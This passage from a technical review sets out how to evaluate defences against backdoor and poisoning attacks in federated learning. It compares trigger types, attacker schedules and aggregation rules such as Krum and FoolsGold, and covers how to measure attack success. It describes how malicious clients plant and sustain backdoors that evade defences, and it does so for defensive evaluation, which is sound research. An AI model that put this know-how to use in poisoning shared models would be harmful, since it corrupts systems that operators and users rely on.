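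The five attacks differ mainly in their triggers. The fixed-trigger attack puts the same small patch of pixels on every image. DBA splits its trigger among the malicious clients, and the test images carry the whole trigger. Edge-case attacks add no pattern and use rare natural inputs that honest clients seldom hold. A3FL and IBA optimise the trigger against the shared model. A3FL adjusts a patch, while IBA trains a second network to produce the trigger.

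The next table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 as a percentage, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. RFA approximates the geometric median, and RobustLR reverses the server's step for parameters on which too few clients agree.

| | Fixed | Distributed | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100 |
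| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100 | 100 |
| RobustLR | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 |

An evaluator who tested Krum only on fixed and distributed triggers could conclude that it nearly eliminates backdoors. But the edge-case attack and A3FL each succeed against Krum about a third of the time, and Krum has no effect on IBA. FoolsGold looks good only when tested on the edge-case attack.

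RobustLR has the best results in the table after Krum, but they are not good evidence for the rule. Its ASR reached 100% at some point during each of the five attacks, so the averages depend on when ASR is measured. On FEMNIST it stopped four of the five attacks almost completely, but its accuracy without any attack was 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg.

The trimmed mean and RFA do surprisingly badly against the fixed trigger, much worse than plain averaging. The server's learning rate, rather than the rules themselves, may partly explain this. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every defence that involves one, and their separate experiment shows that a low rate slows a backdoor down but makes it last longer. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-trigger backdoor was weaker under FedAvg than under the trimmed mean but lasted 263 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 20, as a lower rate would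 produce. An evaluator should use the same rate for FedAvg as for the defence, because otherwise a defence can appear to resist an attack that only needs more time.

Rules that exclude suspicious clients did no better against IBA. Dao and colleagues told Multi-Krum how many malicious clients were in each round, which no real server would know. Even then, ASR was 100%, although Multi-Krum flagged 81.8% of IBA's malicious updates. Flagging the same number of clients at random would have caught fewer than one malicious update in five, so their results table contradicts their description of detection against the optimised triggers as near-random. Multi-Krum detected IBA about as well as it detected the fixed trigger, whose ASR it held to 12.2%.

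BackdoorIndicator, Li and Dai's defence, flagged 99.3% of IBA's malicious updates, along with nearly all the honest ones, but ASR was again 100%. A failure to detect malicious updates therefore doesn't explain the result. IBA's trigger can probably fool a model that nobody has poisoned, in which case excluding malicious updates cannot stop the attack.

This makes IBA an awkward test of an aggregation rule, and it may also be too slow for some deployments. In the version of the benchmark published at ICLR 2026, Dao and colleagues report that most backdoor attacks need so much training time and computation that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline. IBA's malicious clients, for example, keep training their trigger network until it works well enough locally. An evaluator could reasonably leave out such an attack for a network of phones with strict deadlines, if they show that the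 deadline excludes it. The case for leaving it out is weaker when the clients are a few hospitals or banks with plenty of hardware.

### Attacks that fail without a defence

On FEMNIST, the distributed trigger reached an ASR of 0.1% against each of Krum, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold. The attack also failed against FedAvg, where it reached 0.2%, so these low rates are not good evidence that the three defenses work.

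An attack can therefore count in a defence's favour only if it works against the undefended baseline. The reduction in ASR that a defence $D$ can claim against an attack $a$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\text{FedAvg}, a) - \mathrm{ASR}(D, a) \;\leq\; \mathrm{ASR}(\text{FedAvg}, a)$$

so on FEMNIST the distributed trigger left 0.2 percentage points for any defence to remove. Readers can apply this check only if the paper reports a FedAvg row for every attack, under the same conditions as the defence.

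The distributed trigger can be a strong attack. Ye and colleagues often measured an ASR above 90% with it, but their rounds typically had seven or eight attackers. Dao and colleagues had about one per round on CIFAR-10 and three on FEMNIST. They attribute their weak results to a lack of synchronisation. In the original experiments with this attack, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, so their trigger fragments reinforced one another, whereas random sampling scatters the attackers across rounds. When the benchmark restored the original arrangement, the attack became stronger and lasted longer.

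If an attack fails against FedAvg, the evaluator should strengthen it, with more malicious clients or a longer attack, and run the stronger version against every defence. If it still fails against FedAvg, the evaluator should remove it from the suite. Deciding whether an attack works takes some judgement. Dao and colleagues treat a backdoor as alive while its ASR exceeds 50%, and by that standard neither the distributed trigger nor the edge-case attack worked against FedAvg on CIFAR-10. Requiring 50% is probably too strict, because an attack that succeeds 46.6% of the time is still a serious problem, and a defence that reduced this to 2% would be useful. An ASR of 0.2%, however, is too low to count as working under any threshold.

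The requirement applies only to evidence in a defence's favour. Some attacks succeed more often against a defence than against plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, for example, the distributed trigger reached 61.6% under RFA and 37.8% under FedAvg. An attack built to exploit one particular rule might have no effect on FedAvg. If such an attack succeeds against the defence, the evaluator should report it, because the defence has created a new weakness.

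### One round or many

An attacker who expects to take part only once has to plant the backdoor in a single round, so the malicious clients scale up their updates until they outweigh the honest ones. An attacker who expects to return can send updates of ordinary size and let them accumulate. Published evaluations use both patterns, and Dao and colleagues tested the same fixed trigger both ways on CIFAR-10. The figures are ASR in per cent.

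| | Many rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| RobustLR | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 23.3 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |

The trimmed mean goes from one of the worst defences to one of the best, and Krum does the reverse. An author who proposed either rule could present it as a success by reporting the column that favours it, and many published papers have made each choice.

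The reversal follows from how the rules work. A scaled update is long and contains extreme values, so clipping and trimming both work against it. The many-round attack leaves little to clip or trim. Dao and colleagues suggest that the scaled updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum, which favors updates that are close together, selects from them. But on handwritten characters Krum held the one-round attack to 0.6%, so its failure against that attack must also depend on the dataset, the model or the number of attackers.

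A defence that stops only the one-round attack may add little in practice, because monitoring main-task accuracy might catch that attack anyway. According to *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, early attacks that scaled up their updates sharply reduced main-task accuracy on non-IID data, and an operator may notice a sudden drop. The one-round test is still worth running because it reveals failures, such as Krum's, that the many-round test misses.

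### How many clients attack, and how often the server picks them

The experiments described so far put the malicious share at 10%, 20% or 30% of clients. A higher share usually makes a test harder for the defence, but the number of attackers in each round matters more than the overall share, and under random sampling that number varies. If the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and the server draws ten, the probability of drawing exactly $j$ malicious clients is

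$$P(j) = \frac{\binom{10}{j}\binom{90}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

The chance that a round includes no malicious clients is 33%, with 41% for one and 26% for two or more. If the server uses a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, about a quarter of rounds have too many attackers for it, even though the average is one malicious client per round.

Many evaluators avoid this variation by fixing the schedule. Dao and colleagues note that some papers have an attacker take part at fixed intervals, while others have all the attackers take part continuously. If exactly one malicious client appears each time, a defence set for one attacker is never tested with any other number. A fixed schedule can also favour the attacker, for example by bringing together the clients that hold parts of a distributed trigger. Random sampling is closer to how a real server works and is the better default. Giving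 the defence the true number of attackers in each round, as in the Multi-Krum test, also removes the difficulty of a varying number, and evaluators should at least report this with their results.

A very low share of malicious clients can make any rule look robust. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with more than 300,000 users as clients and 50 clients per round. An untargeted attack did considerable damage at a malicious share of 20%, but the attacker would need to control over 60,000 devices, which Khan and colleagues consider impractical. Below 2%, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging. They conclude that researchers should test under the limits a large system imposes. This is sensible advice for deciding whether a system needs a defence, but it leads to poor comparisons between defences, because they would all have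 looked equally good at a share of 1%.

The 2% figure also should not reassure anyone about backdoors. A backdoor can use parameters that honest clients hardly change, so it does not have to outweigh those clients on the main task, as an untargeted attack does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted a backdoor with only one malicious client in one round. Finding the threshold for backdoors, if there is one, would require repeating the experiment with a backdoor attack.

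Papers rarely mention whether the malicious clients train on the same data. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods meant to make backdoors last longer, lost much of their advantage when the malicious clients had different datasets. The clients' updates then tended to point in different directions. The benchmark gives each malicious client its own data, which makes the attack weaker. But its attackers may share triggers and model updates, and nothing obvious would stop them from sharing training data too.

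### Data, dataset and model

Non-IID data makes defence harder, and how much harder can depend on how evaluators create it. Khan and colleagues compared two ways of creating it, the Dirichlet method and one they call FCJ, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. FCJ sorts clients into as many groups as there are classes and gives each group extra examples of one class. Under FCJ, all clients have about the same amount of data, and clients in the same group have nearly the same mix of classes. They trained with the trimmed mean while a fifth of the clients carried out an untargeted attack.

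| Division of the data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FCJ, mildest | 89% | 84% |
| FCJ, strongest | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, mildest | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, strongest | 86% | 59% |

Under the strongest settings, the attack lowered accuracy by 9 points with FCJ and 27 with the Dirichlet method, though a paper could describe both as highly non-IID. A stronger untargeted attack brought accuracy under the Dirichlet method down to 51%. Without an attack, the two methods differ by only 2 points, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal the difference in robustness. Khan and colleagues attribute this difference to FCJ's groups, which give each honest client near-copies, so honest updates form tight clusters instead of scattering as they do under the Dirichlet method. This explanation should also apply to backdoors, since they exploit the same spread.

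Simple image datasets can limit the damage from untargeted attacks, but they don't protect against backdoors. The same experimenters found that an untargeted attack by 20% of clients lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST, which they call intrinsically robust, while the drop reached 50% on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, which also consists of small greyscale characters, backdoors against FedAvg reached attack success rates of 65.2% with the fixed trigger, 91.6% with the edge-case attack and 97.6% with IBA. Fung and colleagues made a digit classifier misclassify nearly every 1.

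Changing the dataset changes which attacks succeed and can reverse a defence's results. The table compares the two datasets in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, with ASR in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, edge-case | 46.6 | 91.6 |
| FedAvg, A3FL | 96.9 | 60.1 |
| Krum, edge-case | 32.5 | 96.5 |
| Krum, A3FL | 31.9 | 3.4 |

They attribute A3FL's weaker results on FEMNIST to the small greyscale images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger. On that dataset, Krum kept the attack success rates of the fixed trigger, the distributed trigger and A3FL below 4%, so an evaluator who skipped the edge-case attack and IBA would have found no weakness in Krum.

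Detection rates are just as unstable across datasets. With a fixed trigger, FLAME flagged 11.5% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 69.4% on FEMNIST, while Multi-Krum's rate fell from 83.0% to 26.3%. The effect of the images themselves can't be isolated, because the model, the number of clients and the division of the data change along with the dataset. Khan and colleagues saw a similar drop with an untargeted attack. FLDetector made no detection errors on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even when they added small disturbances to the features or labels, but it missed every malicious client on FEMNIST.

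Accuracy measured on balanced data can also overstate how well a method will handle unbalanced data. When Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images in every class except one, overall accuracy under an untargeted attack was 48%, higher than the 42.66% they had measured with balanced data. But the average of the ten class accuracies was only 27%, because the model still did fairly well on the one common class, which dominated the total. Evaluators whose real data is unbalanced should report accuracy for each class along with MTA.

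The evidence on how model size affects defences is mixed. Ye and colleagues found more failures with larger networks, whereas Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues state that existing defences work less well on lightweight models, the kind suited to phones. Both could be right, since the defences, data and attacks differ. Benchmarks also often test an attack on a different model from the one used in the attack's own paper. In *IBA*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 experiments from a trained nine-layer network, but the benchmark uses an 18-layer network of another design, so its results for IBA do not directly replicate theirs. The safest choice is the model that the operator intends to deploy, and a researcher with no deployment in mind should try at least two sizes.

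### A minimum suite

Nobody can test every combination of these choices. *Bkd-FedGNN*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on federated models for graph data, varied 13 factors and covered 1,725 configurations. A much smaller suite can catch the failures described above if each test checks for a weakness that the others do not cover.

| Test | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No attack, with FedAvg and with the defence | Shows what the defence costs in accuracy by itself |
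| Fixed trigger over many rounds, random sampling | Malicious updates have ordinary size, which defeats the trimmed mean and clipping |
| Fixed trigger in one round, scaled updates | Exposes rules that mistake a group of attackers for a consensus, as Krum did on CIFAR-10 |
| Rare natural inputs over many rounds | Defeated Krum on FEMNIST when fixed and distributed triggers did not |
| Optimised trigger over many rounds, such as A3FL | A strong attack that still separates defences, with ASR from 31.9% to 100% on CIFAR-10 |
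| Distributed trigger, several attackers in the same round | No single client trains on the full trigger, and random sampling alone makes the attack too weak |

Each attack also has to be run against FedAvg. A defence that passes all of them should then face an attack designed to defeat it. A3FL is a better choice than IBA for comparing aggregation rules, because IBA reached a 100% success rate against all but one of them on CIFAR-10, so its results do little to show which rule is better. IBA should be included as an extra test if a real attacker would have the resources to run it, and its success rate on an unpoisoned model should be reported too.

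The tests should cover at least two datasets, including one that is naturally divided among clients, such as FEMNIST. The evaluator can split the other using a mild and a strong Dirichlet setting and state the formula. Making 10% of clients malicious allows comparison with existing results, and a second share should reflect how many clients an attacker could realistically control in the intended system. With five attacks, three data settings and two malicious shares, the defence and FedAvg each require 30 runs, plus three without an attack, before any repeats.

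An evaluator who cannot run that many attacks should drop the distributed trigger first. On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, every rule that failed to stop it did worse against at least one other attack, so leaving it out would not have hidden a failing defence. The one-round attack and the rare natural inputs are harder to drop, because each exposed a failure of Krum that testing with the fixed trigger over many rounds had not.

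## Measuring the two scores correctly

Main-task accuracy (MTA) can fall because a defence discards useful updates or because an attack damages the model. An evaluator who measures it only under attack cannot tell which. Four training runs separate the two effects: FedAvg and the defence, each with and without the attack, using the same division of the data, the same network and the same number of rounds. Write $A(D, a)$ for the accuracy under defence $D$ and attack $a$. The total loss compared with undisturbed training is then

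$$A(\text{FedAvg}, \text{none}) - A(D, a) = \underbrace{A(\text{FedAvg}, \text{none}) - A(D, \text{none})}_{\text{cost of the defence}} + \underbrace{A(D, \text{none}) - A(D, a)}_{\text{damage by the attack}}$$

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for this calculation. The defence, also called DROP, clusters updates by distance and penalises clients that repeatedly land in the suspicious cluster. It then trains a replacement model to imitate the accepted clients' models on synthetic images. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, FedAvg reached 87.56% accuracy and DROP reached 76.07%. When a fifth of the clients planted a backdoor, DROP reached 76.05%. The defence itself therefore accounts for almost all of the 11.5-point drop from FedAvg's accuracy without an attack.

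The run without an attack should start from an untrained model, because a model that FedAvg has already trained can hide a defence's inability to learn. Dao and colleagues start their attacks from such a model, but they measure the cost in accuracy separately, by training from scratch under each rule. FedAvg reached 74.8% and FoolsGold only 10.2%. (These results appear under a heading for FEMNIST, but the table names no dataset, and 74.8% is close to the 74.0% that their CIFAR-10 model reached. If the figures are for CIFAR-10, FoolsGold learned nothing.)

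Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) leave out some of these reference points in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, which proposes FedMAST, a defence that combines several kinds of evidence about each update, including the client's history. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy was 95.74% before the attack, which their configuration table schedules for round 20, so training presumably started from a model already trained on the task. The accuracy is also surprisingly high for a network of about 0.27 million parameters, since Syros and colleagues' undefended 18-layer network reached 87.56%. Without an attack-free FedAvg result, readers cannot tell whether FedMAST reduces accuracy.

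### Accuracy by class and by client

Two models with the same MTA can have very different accuracy on a particular class. In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which relabelled dogs as cats. Their defence, Secure-CHG, filters unusual updates early in training and later weights clients by their estimated contribution, which depends partly on how badly the model fits their data. The table gives percentages averaged over the last 30 rounds. The column for the other classes is calculated from the first two columns, assuming classes of equal size.

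| | All classes | Dogs | Other nine classes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.45 | 19.52 | 65.0 | 47.12 |
| Trimmed mean | 62.35 | 31.28 | 65.8 | 37.80 |
| Secure-CHG | 60.50 | 49.87 | 61.7 | 18.84 |

Overall accuracy, shown in the first column, is practically the same for FedAvg and Secure-CHG, so an evaluator who looked only at that column would miss both the benefit and the drawback of the defence. Under Secure-CHG, the model recognises two and a half times as many dogs, but its accuracy on the other nine classes is about three points lower.

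The same problem arises with clients. If client $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of all the data and the model has accuracy $a_k$ on that client's data, then accuracy on the pooled data is

$$\mathrm{MTA} = \sum_k p_k\, a_k$$

With 100 clients of equal size, five clients can each lose ten points of accuracy while MTA falls by only half a point. A defence that excludes unusual updates could easily produce this pattern, since it tends to exclude the same clients repeatedly.

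FedMAST repeatedly excluded the same clients. In an experiment with non-IID data, it rejected five honest clients 83% of the time they took part and the other honest clients 19% of the time. MTA fell only from 95.74% to 95.26%. If the whole drop had fallen on those five clients, each would have lost nearly ten points, but it could equally have been spread across all clients. Subramanian and colleagues report no accuracy for individual clients. The five clients' mix of classes was fairly typical, so the model may have learned what it needed for them from other clients. But their images may have been unusual in a way that class counts don't capture.

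They could have checked this, because each client had set aside a fifth of its data for testing. But that is only about 100 images per client, so at 95% accuracy each client's score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. Even if the model were equally accurate for all 100 clients, the worst score would probably be around six points below the average by chance. It would be better to pool the test data of the clients that the defence rejects most often and compare the model's accuracy on it with FedAvg's. Five such clients together have about 500 test images, which reduces the sampling error to about one point.

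### Which triggered inputs to count

Attack success rate (ASR) excludes images from the target class, and counting them can overstate it considerably. CIFAR-10, for example, has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. Suppose the target label is "bird" and a perfect model ignores the trigger. The model correctly labels the 1,000 triggered birds as birds, so counting all 10,000 images gives an ASR of 10% instead of the correct 0%.

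More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of test inputs that belong to the target class, and let $r$ be the share of those inputs that receive the target label when triggered. The rate over all inputs is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{ASR} + \pi r$$

With $\pi = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, a true ASR of 5% becomes 14.5%, while one of 100% stays the same. The mistake therefore makes good defences look worse and narrows their lead over bad ones. It matters more when there are fewer classes. In a balanced two-class task, such as classifying posts as positive or negative, a perfect model that ignores the trigger would have a measured ASR of 50%.

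Some attacks target only one class of input. Syros and colleagues place a trigger on images of planes so that the model classifies them as horses, and they compute ASR only on triggered planes. The usual ASR is broader and includes triggered images from every class except the target. A defence could score differently on the two measures even with the same trigger, so papers should name the classes tested.

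ASR also has to be measured by counting how often the model predicts the target label, not by averaging a loss. The usual loss for one triggered input is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target label. Suppose a model gives that label a probability of 0.99 on nine of ten triggered inputs and a probability of one in a billion on the tenth. Its average loss is 2.08, not much better than the 2.30 of uniform guessing among ten classes, because the tenth input dominates the average. ASR is 90%, but someone who judged the attack by its loss could conclude that it had failed.

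### What a clean model scores

Even with the target class left out, a model without a backdoor seldom has an ASR of zero, because it sometimes mistakes other inputs for the target class. If its accuracy on ten balanced classes is $a$ and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, it assigns the target label to about $(1-a)/9$ of the inputs, which is 1.1% at 90% accuracy and 5.6% at 50%. Evaluators need to measure the actual rate because real errors are uneven, and a trigger may cover part of the object or resemble the target class. On Wang and colleagues' Twitter task, the rate was 9.5% with no attack.

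The baseline attack success rate (ASR) for a given defence and trigger is the ASR of a model trained under that defence with no malicious clients. Only the amount by which a measured ASR exceeds this baseline is evidence of poisoning.

Optimised triggers can have a very high floor. Dao and colleagues found ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning, and they name IBA as an example of this type of attack. They explain that the trigger acts as a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern of small changes that makes a model misclassify many images. Excluding malicious updates cannot remove this weakness, but an aggregation rule might reduce it indirectly by changing what the model learns. They tentatively explain RobustLR's better results against such triggers this way. If the floor is 60%, a defence that reduces ASR from 100% to 60% has removed the whole effect of the poisoning,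 though the attack still succeeds more often than not.

If the attack uses an optimised trigger, the evaluator has to let the attacker optimise it against the clean model before measuring the floor for attack success rate. A trigger taken from a poisoned run may suit the poisoned model better, which would make the measured floor too low.

The floor changes how to interpret the backdoor results in *Secure-CHG*. Che and colleagues had malicious clients add a 3×3-pixel trigger to their images, and averaged the scores over rounds 31 to 80. FedAvg had an ASR of 23.43% and an MTA of 43.29%. Secure-CHG had an ASR of 9.38%, which they describe as very low, and an MTA of 48.28%. They give no ASR for a clean model, but the even-error formula gives a floor of about 6% at these accuracies. They also do not state whether they excluded the target class in this experiment. If they included it, a clean model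 whose predictions are spread evenly over ten classes would have an ASR of 10% whatever its accuracy, so Secure-CHG's 9.38% would not indicate any backdoor effect.

On either reading, the attack added only about 13 to 17 points to a clean model's score. Secure-CHG may well have removed most of that, but success against such a weak attack is little evidence that it would stop a strong one. The low accuracy is also a problem. The network had reached about 60% in the label-flipping experiment, so if the backdoor experiment used the same network and data, something lowered accuracy by 17 points even under FedAvg. A run without an attack would have shown whether the backdoor was responsible.

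According to the abstract, Secure-CHG reduces backdoor attack success by a factor of 2.3 compared with Krum and 2.0 compared with the trimmed mean, but the backdoor table has no results for Krum. In the label-flipping experiment, the factors are 2.2 for Multi-Krum and 2.0 for the trimmed mean, so the abstract's claim is probably based on that experiment.

### Which rounds to report

ASR changes from round to round, so any single figure depends on which rounds the evaluator includes. Dao and colleagues report the mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the peak over all rounds, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds ASR stays above 50% after the attack stops. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with mean and peak in per cent.

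| Rule and attack | Mean | Peak | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, fixed trigger | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 |
| FedAvg, edge-case | 46.6 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Median, edge-case | 50.7 | 99.5 | 26 |
| FoolsGold, edge-case | 14.5 | 92.3 | 2 |
| RobustLR, edge-case | 2.8 | 100 | 133 |
| Krum, A3FL | 31.9 | 58.0 | 3 |
| Krum, distributed trigger | 1.8 | 9.8 | 0 |

With RobustLR, the edge-case attack's mean ASR is near zero over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but at some point every edge-case test input received the target label, and the backdoor's lifespan is 133 rounds. The backdoor cannot simply have persisted from such a low level, so ASR must have risen again after the attackers left. Training may have been unstable, with the model sometimes giving most inputs the target label. RobustLR's poor accuracy without an attack fits this explanation, but only the MTA from the same rounds could confirm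 it.

Peak ASRs are comparable only over the same number of rounds, because the highest of 600 noisy values will usually exceed the highest of 100. Lifespan depends heavily on the 50% threshold, which gives the edge-case attack against FedAvg a lifespan of zero. For IBA on CIFAR-10, the lifespan is 299 rounds under nearly every rule, which is about as long as the experiment ran. If IBA's trigger already succeeds on a clean model 60% of the time, ASR can stay above 50% even after the backdoor is gone. Setting the threshold some distance above the clean model's ASR would avoid this.

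Stopping a test too early can also favour a defence. In Che and colleagues' label-flipping experiment, Multi-Krum held the attack off for about 20 rounds and then failed, with an average ASR of 41.97% over the next 30. A 20-round test would have made it look effective. Che and colleagues attribute the failure to convergence, arguing that updates from honest and malicious clients shrink and become harder to tell apart as the model stops changing.

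Averages over long windows can hide a rise of this kind. Subramanian and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over the last 100 of 200 rounds, along with some final-round figures. When half of the clients in each round were malicious, FedMAST's mean ASR was 8.15%, but its final-round ASR was 14.32%. The difference may be ordinary fluctuation or a backdoor that was still growing, and we would need the full curve or a longer run to tell which. The choice of window also affected the ASR reported for their baselines. Against an attack designed to evade FedMAST, FLAME's ASR was 32.84% over all 200 rounds and 26.23% over the last 100.

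A standard deviation helps, but it doesn't capture the order of the ASR values. If ASR is zero for 50 rounds and 100% for the next 50, the mean and standard deviation are both 50 points, the same as if ASR alternated between zero and 100% every round. In the first case, the defence has failed permanently, while in the second, the final ASR depends on when training stops.

Syros and colleagues argue that a defence should keep ASR low in every round in which the model is accurate enough to use, because training might end in any of them. Over 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, they found that ASR under FLIP and FLAME fluctuated widely, while under DROP it stayed near zero. They formalise consistency from the attacker's side. Let $K$ be the set of rounds in which MTA is at least $\lambda$. The attack is consistent if

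$$\min_{t \in K} \mathrm{ASR}_t \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the success rate the attacker wants. A defence can break this condition without being safe, since one bad round for the attacker is enough to break it. The corresponding requirement for a defence is

$$\max_{t \in K} \mathrm{ASR}_t \leq \tau'$$

where $\tau'$ is the highest rate the operator can tolerate.

This requirement also needs a condition on accuracy, because if a defence never produces a usable model, $K$ is empty and the requirement holds trivially. In one of Syros and colleagues' non-IID experiments, FLAME had an ASR of 0.0% but an MTA of 10%, which is no better than guessing. They also tested DROP on ten combinations of client training settings, chosen because undefended training reached at least 80% accuracy and the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time. DROP's accuracy was also low, below 80% in seven of the ten.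 Evaluators should therefore fix the accuracy threshold $\lambda$ before they see the results and report how many rounds meet it.

Operators often use a rule to choose which model to deploy, and the evaluator should apply the same rule and report the ASR of the chosen model. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso et al., 2026) builds on a system in which separate groups of clients each produce a candidate model and the network keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a public validation set. A backdoored candidate can be selected this way. The paper makes the selection criterion replaceable because some attacks pass an accuracy test. When a model is chosen by its validation accuracy, the evaluator should measure MTA on data that played no part in the choice, because the chosen model's validation score is partly luck.

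For most evaluations, the best report is a plot of MTA and ASR for every round, along with the mean over a stated window and the highest ASR among rounds with acceptable accuracy. The plot also shows temporary damage to the main task. When Dao and colleagues attacked a tweet sentiment classifier, its accuracy dropped by more than three points at the start of the attack and then recovered, while ASR stayed above 95%.

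### Errors in attack code

All of these measurements depend on the code applying the trigger and the defence correctly. Dao and colleagues found several errors in published implementations.

| Error | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The code adds the trigger after transformations such as normalisation | Most attacks | The tested trigger may be one that no real image can carry |
| It clips poisoned inputs to between −2 and 2, when valid values lie between 0 and 1 | A3FL | The attack became significantly weaker once they fixed this |
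| It miscalculates the distances between clusters in the DeepSight defence | 3DFed | DeepSight became much worse at detecting malicious updates |
| It trains and tests the backdoor on the same dataset | Neurotoxin | A high ASR may partly reflect memorised examples |

They describe the effects for A3FL and 3DFed only in words, and the other two entries follow from the nature of the error. The first error can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is, while the others would all make it look stronger. Normalisation subtracts a typical value from each pixel and divides by a typical spread. Suppose these are 0.4 and 0.2, and raw pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so that white becomes 3. A trigger pixel set to 1 after normalisation then corresponds to a raw value of 0.6, a medium grey, and one set to 4 corresponds to 1.2, which is brighter than white. A real attacker has to put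 the trigger on an image before the model's software processes it, so the first trigger would be fainter than intended and the second would be impossible.

(Neurotoxin's original tests also turned one chosen class into another, while most studies send every class to one target. This isn't a coding error, but it makes the ASR hard to compare with other papers.)

Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their code may contain mistakes, and one of their results is a reason to inspect it. In each of the five attacks on CIFAR-10, FLDetector caught exactly 20% of malicious updates, and exactly 40% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Attacks with such different triggers would normally produce at least slightly different figures. The identical figures may have an explanation other than a bug, such as a detector that acted in only a few rounds.

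Three simple tests would catch many such errors. The evaluator can save some triggered images as ordinary files, load them again as a user would, and check that ASR is unchanged. The evaluator can also run the attack code with no poisoned examples, which should give the same ASR as a clean model. Finally, the evaluator can confirm that no image used for poisoning appears in the test set.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

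If a test set has $n$ triggered inputs and the true ASR is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Leaving out the target class on CIFAR-10 gives $n = 9{,}000$ test images. At an ASR of 50%, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about one point either way. At an ASR of 5%, it extends less than half a point either way.

Edge-case tests use far fewer inputs because rare natural images are hard to collect. Dao and colleagues do not give the size of their edge-case test sets, but their reported CIFAR-10 peaks are all consistent with 196 images, and their FEMNIST peaks are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100. The 95% interval around an ASR of 50% extends seven points either way with 196 images and almost ten with 100. Even a measured ASR of zero on 100 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

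This formula accounts only for the choice of test images. Another training run would also differ in the initial model, the division of the data and the clients the server draws. The draw of clients alone can matter a great deal. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set-up, 30 rounds contain 30 malicious updates on average, with a standard deviation of about five. One run could easily have 22 malicious updates in its last 30 rounds and another 38, so their mean ASRs over those rounds would probably differ. More test images would measure each run's ASR more precisely but would not reduce the differences between runs.

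The variation between rounds suggests how large these differences might be. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, an attack that limits the size of its updates had a mean ASR of 85.72% against the trimmed mean, with a standard deviation of 7.73 points over the last 100 rounds. The sampling error for 9,000 images at that rate is 0.37 points, about a twentieth as large. When FLAME was used against the 3DFed attack, the standard deviation was 21.22 points for ASR and 19.44 for MTA.

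Each of those 100 rounds starts from the previous round's model, so neighbouring values are similar. Dividing the standard deviation by ten, as if the rounds were 100 separate experiments, would therefore be a mistake. If the correlation between successive rounds is 0.95 and shrinks by the same factor with each further round, 100 rounds contain about as much information about the mean as three independent measurements. The rounds also all share one division of the data and one starting model. Subramanian and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their standard deviations describe how steady each run was, not how well its result would replicate.

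Accuracy figures vary too. Syros and colleagues measured an MTA of 81.25% for FLIP on CIFAR-10 without an attack, and 83.09%, 81.53% and 82.88% under attacks that poisoned progressively more data. A backdoor is unlikely to make a model nearly two points more accurate, so chance is the more plausible explanation. It would take several runs to support a claim that a defence lowers accuracy by one point.

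The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. If the standard deviation between runs is eight points, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 20 points either way with three runs and about ten with five. Five is a sensible minimum when two defences have similar scores. Evaluators can compare defences more precisely with the same number of runs by using the same client draws, data division and initial model for FedAvg and the defence in each repeat, then analysing the differences. Subramanian and colleagues already match their defences this way within a single run.

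The result of each run should appear alongside the mean. A backdoor sometimes succeeds in one run and fails in the next. Five runs with ASRs of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100% have a mean of 40%, but no run had an ASR near 40%. An operator trains the model once, so they would want to know that the defence failed completely in two of the five runs.

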